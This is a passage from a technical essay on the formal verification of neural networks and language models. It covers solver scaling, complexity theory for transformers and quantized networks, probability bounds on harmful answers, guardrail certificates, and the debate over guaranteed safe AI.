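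A more basic problem is that the gains are for networks of roughly constant size. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two of the four networks from its 2022 version, chosen for their medium size. Better results on the same networks show that solvers are improving, but not how much larger a network they could handle. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed benchmarks for tracking year-to-year progress as a future idea.

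The method that works best on small networks may not be the best on large ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed bounds inside single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in about a second per sample. CROWN's linear bounds had beaten interval arithmetic on small models but did worse than interval arithmetic on GPT-2. These bounds covered only parts of the model, so they did not fully verify its output.

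It is reasonable to expect solvers to keep getting better at verifying networks like those in the competition. Past results give much less support to any forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, for networks a thousand times larger.

### How to measure a scaling law

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark for the 2026 competition, has come closest to measuring how solving cost changes with network size. He trained pairs of image classifiers with the same seven-layer design, one wider than the other, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

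| Images and largest change per pixel | Unanswered, standard width | Unanswered, wider |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Extra width more than doubled the failures in one case and made no difference in another. The networks for 8/255 were trained to resist larger changes, which may have kept more of their neurons stable. They also classified only about 57% of images correctly, compared with about 84% for the 2/255 networks.

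There are enough unanswered queries to change which network looks better. At 2/255, the solver proved that the standard network was correct and robust on 66.0% of images, and the wider one on 60.3%. If all the unanswered queries were safe, the figures would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one.

Two widths are too few to show how solving time grows with network size. A proper experiment would train perhaps eight networks for the same task with the same method, from a few thousand neurons to several million, and repeat each size with different random starting weights. It would vary width and depth separately, since depth loosens bounds in a way that width may not. It would test every network on the same randomly chosen images, unfiltered by any solver, and allow the same changes to them.

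Researchers should fix the solver version and the hardware, and allow at least a day for a random subset of the queries. They should count a query that times out as taking longer than the limit, because dropping it would make large networks look easier than they are. For each query, they should record the time per bounding pass, the gap between the first bound and the lowest output found by an attack, the number of unstable neurons, and the number of subproblems. They should also record the margin where they can, since a larger network may be easier to verify because it is more robust.

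The results could then distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. Over the tested range, growth is polynomial if each doubling of the number of neurons multiplies the median number of subproblems by a roughly constant factor, and exponential if adding a fixed number of neurons does so. Researchers should fit the curve to the smaller networks and check whether it predicts solving times for the largest ones. Rerunning the same queries with each year's solvers would show whether better software changes the shape of the curve or only lowers it.

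## What exact verification can ask of a language model

A verification query needs a set of allowed inputs and a property of the outputs. Both are hard to write down for a language model, and both would be needed even if a verifier could run instantly on a network of any size. Size is also a problem, since the largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters and an open language model such as Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many.

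### Prompts have no natural small region

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of size V allows V^n prompts of length n, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every prompt in the worst case.

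The number of inputs is not the main obstacle, though. A small colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 images. Solvers can cover huge numbers of these in one bounding pass, because the images produced by small pixel changes fill a box and the pass bounds the whole box.

Tokens have no comparable scale, so token 5,001 in the vocabulary is not a slightly larger version of token 5,000. Changing "now" to "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may share no tokens with the original. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open problem to find a neighbourhood of token sequences that is both meaningful and tractable.

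There are two obvious ways to specify the inputs to verify, and both have gaps. One is a box in embedding space, as in the safeNLP benchmark, but most points in such a box correspond to no text. The other is a list of allowed word substitutions. Allowing five choices for each word of a 20-word prompt gives a precise set of about 95 trillion prompts, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

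### "Gives no harmful answer" is not a formal property

A solver can only work with a property that a program could check on any given output, such as "the answer never contains this password." "The model gives no harmful answer" is not such a property, because harm can depend on more than the text of a single answer. The same explanation of a poison may help a doctor or a murderer, and several answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

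In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Even the narrower question of whether code is secure is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Researchers therefore replace the property they care about with a checker, such as a list of forbidden patterns or a classifier trained to recognise toxic text. A proof then covers only what the checker would flag, so a model can satisfy the verified property and still produce kinds of harm that the checker misses.

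### How hard the question is when prompts can be long

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer produce a chosen output. The answer depends heavily on how the input is limited.

| Limit on the transformer or its input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, inputs of any length | Undecidable |
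| Fixed number of bits per value, inputs of any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, problem size counts only the digits of n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, problem size counts n itself | NP-complete |

NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. The last two rows describe the same question but measure size differently. A limit of one million tokens takes only seven digits to write, so a prompt of that length is enormous compared with the number of digits but not compared with the number they represent.

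The last row applies to deployed models, which have a fixed context window. The certificate is the bad prompt, and checking it means running the model. The same argument covers a full conversation if replies have a length limit, the model is deterministic, and the checker is fast. So finding a prompt that breaks such a model is no harder, in the sense of complexity theory, than finding a counterexample for a ReLU network. The hardness results in the table assume a simplified attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether these results also hold for softmax, which real transformers use.

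Other theorems prove much higher complexity, but only by allowing much longer text. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that a similar question is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory, for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. The transformer they construct accepts only inputs in which a long count is written out correctly. The length of the shortest such input can grow roughly like 2^(2^N), where N measures the size of the construction. For N = 10, this is about 10^308, far more tokens than any context window could hold.

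*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they may write intermediate steps without limit. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such model and prompt, whether the model ever stops writing. A deployed model stops when it reaches its length limit, so this theorem doesn't make its behaviour undecidable.

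### Softmax and the exponential function problem

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A complete verifier can finish on a ReLU network because splitting eventually produces linear cases. Softmax is curved everywhere, so splitting never produces such cases, and the proof that ReLU verification is in NP no longer applies.

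*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the verification of networks with smooth activation functions to an open question in logic. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". In the 1950s he asked whether such an algorithm exists if statements may also use the exponential function, and the question was still open in 2023.

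"DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem" proves that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations if and only if the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable is an open question posed by Tarski. The sigmoid is σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the rarer NLReLU is ln(max(0, x) + 1).

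An algorithm for Tarski's problem would answer any verification query, because the query can be written as a statement of the kind he asked about. The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and similar equations describe the other functions.

The other direction uses verification queries to express logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for example, the left side is 0 − ln 3 + ln 1.5, which equals −ln 2. Since logarithms turn products into sums, queries about these networks can also express multiplication, which in turn lets them express a restricted exponential function. Earlier work showed that an algorithm for statements with this restricted function would solve Tarski's full problem. This direction of the proof needs the equation's third term, which comes from NLReLU, an activation function that few networks use.

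Isac and colleagues do not treat softmax, but *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) proves that ordinary formulas with the exponential function can describe both softmax and attention. A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore also give an algorithm for verifying softmax transformers in exact arithmetic, though a negative answer would not immediately rule one out.

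Verification with these functions is linked to Tarski's problem, but nobody has shown that it is undecidable. For a continuous network on a box of inputs, the open question matters only when the minimum output exactly equals the threshold. If the minimum is higher, a solver that keeps dividing the box will eventually get bounds tight enough to prove it. If it is lower, the solver will eventually try an input that shows it. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a small error.

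A deployed language model has finitely many possible prompts and rounds every number, so an algorithm could verify it by trying every prompt, though this would be impractical. The theorem still matters for whether a verifier can be called "complete", meaning that it is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on every query. Isac and colleagues knew of no such algorithm for networks with smooth activation functions, so the guarantee that branch and bound has for ReLU networks does not automatically extend to tools for softmax models.

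### Verifying the rounded network

Computers run networks in finite precision, often quantized to just 4 to 8 bits per value. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded network. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, cite a case in which a verifier had proved a network robust under exact arithmetic, but other researchers found counterexamples for its floating-point version.

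Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard when the property may refer to individual bits of the output. Most theorists believe that such problems are harder than anything in NP. The proof encodes every case of a logical statement in the bits of one number. For example, the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where both are 0 or 1, has two cases for x, which fit in the two-bit number 01. Choosing 10 for y gives the right value in each case, and a single bitwise comparison returns 11, so the statement holds in both. In general, k variables with "for every" need numbers with 2^k bits. The network's inputs supply the choices, and the property checks every case at once.

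This works only if the numbers can have extremely many bits. An 8-bit number has room for three such variables and a 32-bit number for five. The proof allows for much larger widths by specifying the number of bits separately from the network, since a width of 2^100 bits takes only 31 decimal digits to write down.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out how much depends on this choice.

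| How the query gives the network | Linear property | Property about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

Alsmann and colleagues argue that the complexity rises to PSPACE because of the richer property language, not quantization. Their results suggest a slightly different explanation, because properties about bits are harder only when the query also gives the width separately. A deployed network already has its weights in a finite format, so it belongs in the first row. The certificate is again an input, and a checker runs the quantized network on it.

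We can also infer little from the theorem about how fast solvers can get. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. When they allowed the largest change to the pixels, a better encoding raised the number of queries solved from 1 to 54 out of 97, although the problem's complexity class stayed the same. The network is tiny compared with a language model.

Exact verification of a deployed model also has to specify the order of its arithmetic operations. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs if the hardware adds the terms in a different order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference could change which one the model writes.

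### Bounds on the answers to one prompt

BEAVER avoids most of these difficulties by holding the prompt fixed. Wadhwa and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer satisfies a checker. Running the model once gives a probability for every possible next token. The possible answers form a tree of tokens, and each answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path.

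BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Suppose the finished answers that pass the checker have a total probability of 0.60, and those that fail have a total of 0.25. The unexplored answers account for the remaining 0.15, so the probability of passing is between 0.60 and 0.75. BEAVER applies branch and bound to the model's answers instead of its neurons, so it works equally well whether the model uses ReLU, softmax or any other operation.

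The 2026 revision of the paper reports tests on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model and task had 300 prompts, which combined requests from safety benchmarks with adversarial instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of passing is below 90%, and safe otherwise. This standard is much weaker than a "safe" answer to a verification query, since a model could meet it while breaking the rule in one answer out of ten. The table totals the results for all five models.

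| Task | Proved below 90% | Proved at least 90% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Avoid toxic text | 969 | 218 | 313 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples answers at random and adds up their probabilities, while running the model less often. Sampling is less efficient because it repeatedly draws the same likely answers.

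Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the code task, the researchers took the reasoning texts whose draft code passed the checker and bounded the chance that the final answer would fail. That chance was above 10% for 22% of these texts in one model and 49% in the other, which reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

The guarantee covers only the prompts that were tested. A statistical version extends it to a defined collection of prompts. In a privacy task where failing means revealing an email address from a leaked set, each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence. Real attackers may write prompts unlike those in the collection. The bounds also apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to failures the checker detects.

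Length is the most serious restriction. The answers had at most 32 tokens, or 16 in the privacy task. If a model gives each token in its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, that answer has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the probability would be spread over far too many answers to examine one by one.

### Certificates for the last step of a guardrail

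Companies often protect a language model with a guardrail, a second model that scores text and blocks whatever looks harmful. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues published formal certificates for such guardrails. They trained three themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and considered only toxic text.

Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step of each guardrail. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers x, and the final layer computes the score σ(w·x + b). They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each guardrail and drew boxes around the resulting values of x. The lowest score in a box is easy to find because each coordinate can take its worst value independently of the others. If that score is above the blocking threshold, the guardrail would block every point in the box.

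Verification returned "unsafe" for all three guardrails, because each would let through some points in the boxes. The proof added little here. Some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes had scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, so running the guardrail on them already showed that it would let them through.

A second version replaces the boxes with a probability distribution fitted to the same points and computes how much of the distribution lies above the threshold.

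| Guardrail | Certified at the balanced threshold | Certified at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

BERT's certified share was 100%, but in a separate test at the cautious threshold, it blocked 59 of the 100 harmless prompts along with all 100 toxic ones. The Llama guardrail also caught all 100 toxic prompts, with very few false alarms, yet its certified share was only 80%. The certificate therefore seems to depend on how well the fitted distribution matches real prompts as well as on how good the guardrail is.

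These certificates do not cover the transformer that converts text into x. A toxic prompt could map to a point outside every box, and a failing point inside a box may not correspond to any prompt. The certificates also do not cover other kinds of harm or the guardrails that companies use in practice.

### Turning a transformer into a weighted automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads a string. Each move has a weight, and the automaton scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Algorithms for comparing and checking such automata have existed for decades.

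The proposal takes a transformer with a single attention layer, rewrites its attention as running totals, and evaluates the model on every string up to a chosen length. It arranges the results in a table with one row for each possible beginning of a string and one column for each possible ending. If the table's rank is low enough, standard linear algebra recovers an automaton that matches the model exactly on strings up to that length. Otherwise the automaton is approximate, and its error depends on how far the table is from having low rank.

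With a vocabulary of 100,000 and strings of at most two tokens, the table has about 10^10 rows and as many columns, so filling it takes about 10^20 evaluations. Each extra token of length multiplies that by 10^10. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the exponential cost and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

The first step also has two problems. The running totals use a quantity computed from the last token, so the rewritten model would need that token before it starts reading the string. As printed, the formulas also divide by the total weight one time too many. Neither problem is fatal, because the table depends only on the model's outputs, not on how they are computed.

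The proposal includes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton's. Even a perfect match would not show that the outputs are harmless, because someone would still have to state a property and prove it for the automaton. The theorem does not cover models with many layers, or strings longer than the chosen limit unless those strings are known to be rare.

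### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want guarantees far broader than any of these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that their systems are safe. They compare this to the standards for critical infrastructure. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. They think such guarantees could plausibly be achieved for AI systems that remain competitive with systems that lack them.

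Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* argues from computational hardness that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast on every system. But guaranteed safety does not require all three. A regulator could accept a verifier that rejects many good systems, as long as it never approves a bad one. Developers could also design a system and its proof together, for example by having a powerful model write a small controller and a safety proof, which a simple program can check. NP-hardness does not rule out either approach.

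Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification raises a different objection, that proofs are about symbols and we have no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world.

Katz and colleagues proved that certain aircraft collision-avoidance networks never score "clear of conflict" best when an intruder is close and dead ahead. To prove that two aircraft won't collide, they would also have needed a model of how aircraft move, how wrong the sensors can be, and whether the aircraft follows the advice. Engineers can write reasonable models of all three. The harm a chatbot does depends on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a comparable model of that.

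If P equaled NP and someone had a fast verifier for every network, Agarwal's argument would lose most of its force, but Dickson's would be unaffected, and the problem of defining harm would remain. AI systems that can find difficult proofs likewise make the verifier more plausible, but they don't supply a specification or a world model. Most of the disagreement about guaranteed safety therefore concerns specifications and world models, and only a small part depends on NP-hardness.

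Hardness matters most for narrow questions about a finished model. For example, an auditor could reasonably want proof that no prompt of up to 20 tokens makes the model print a particular secret key. This property is precise and doesn't require a model of the outside world, so the only obstacle is the lack of a verifier that can prove it.
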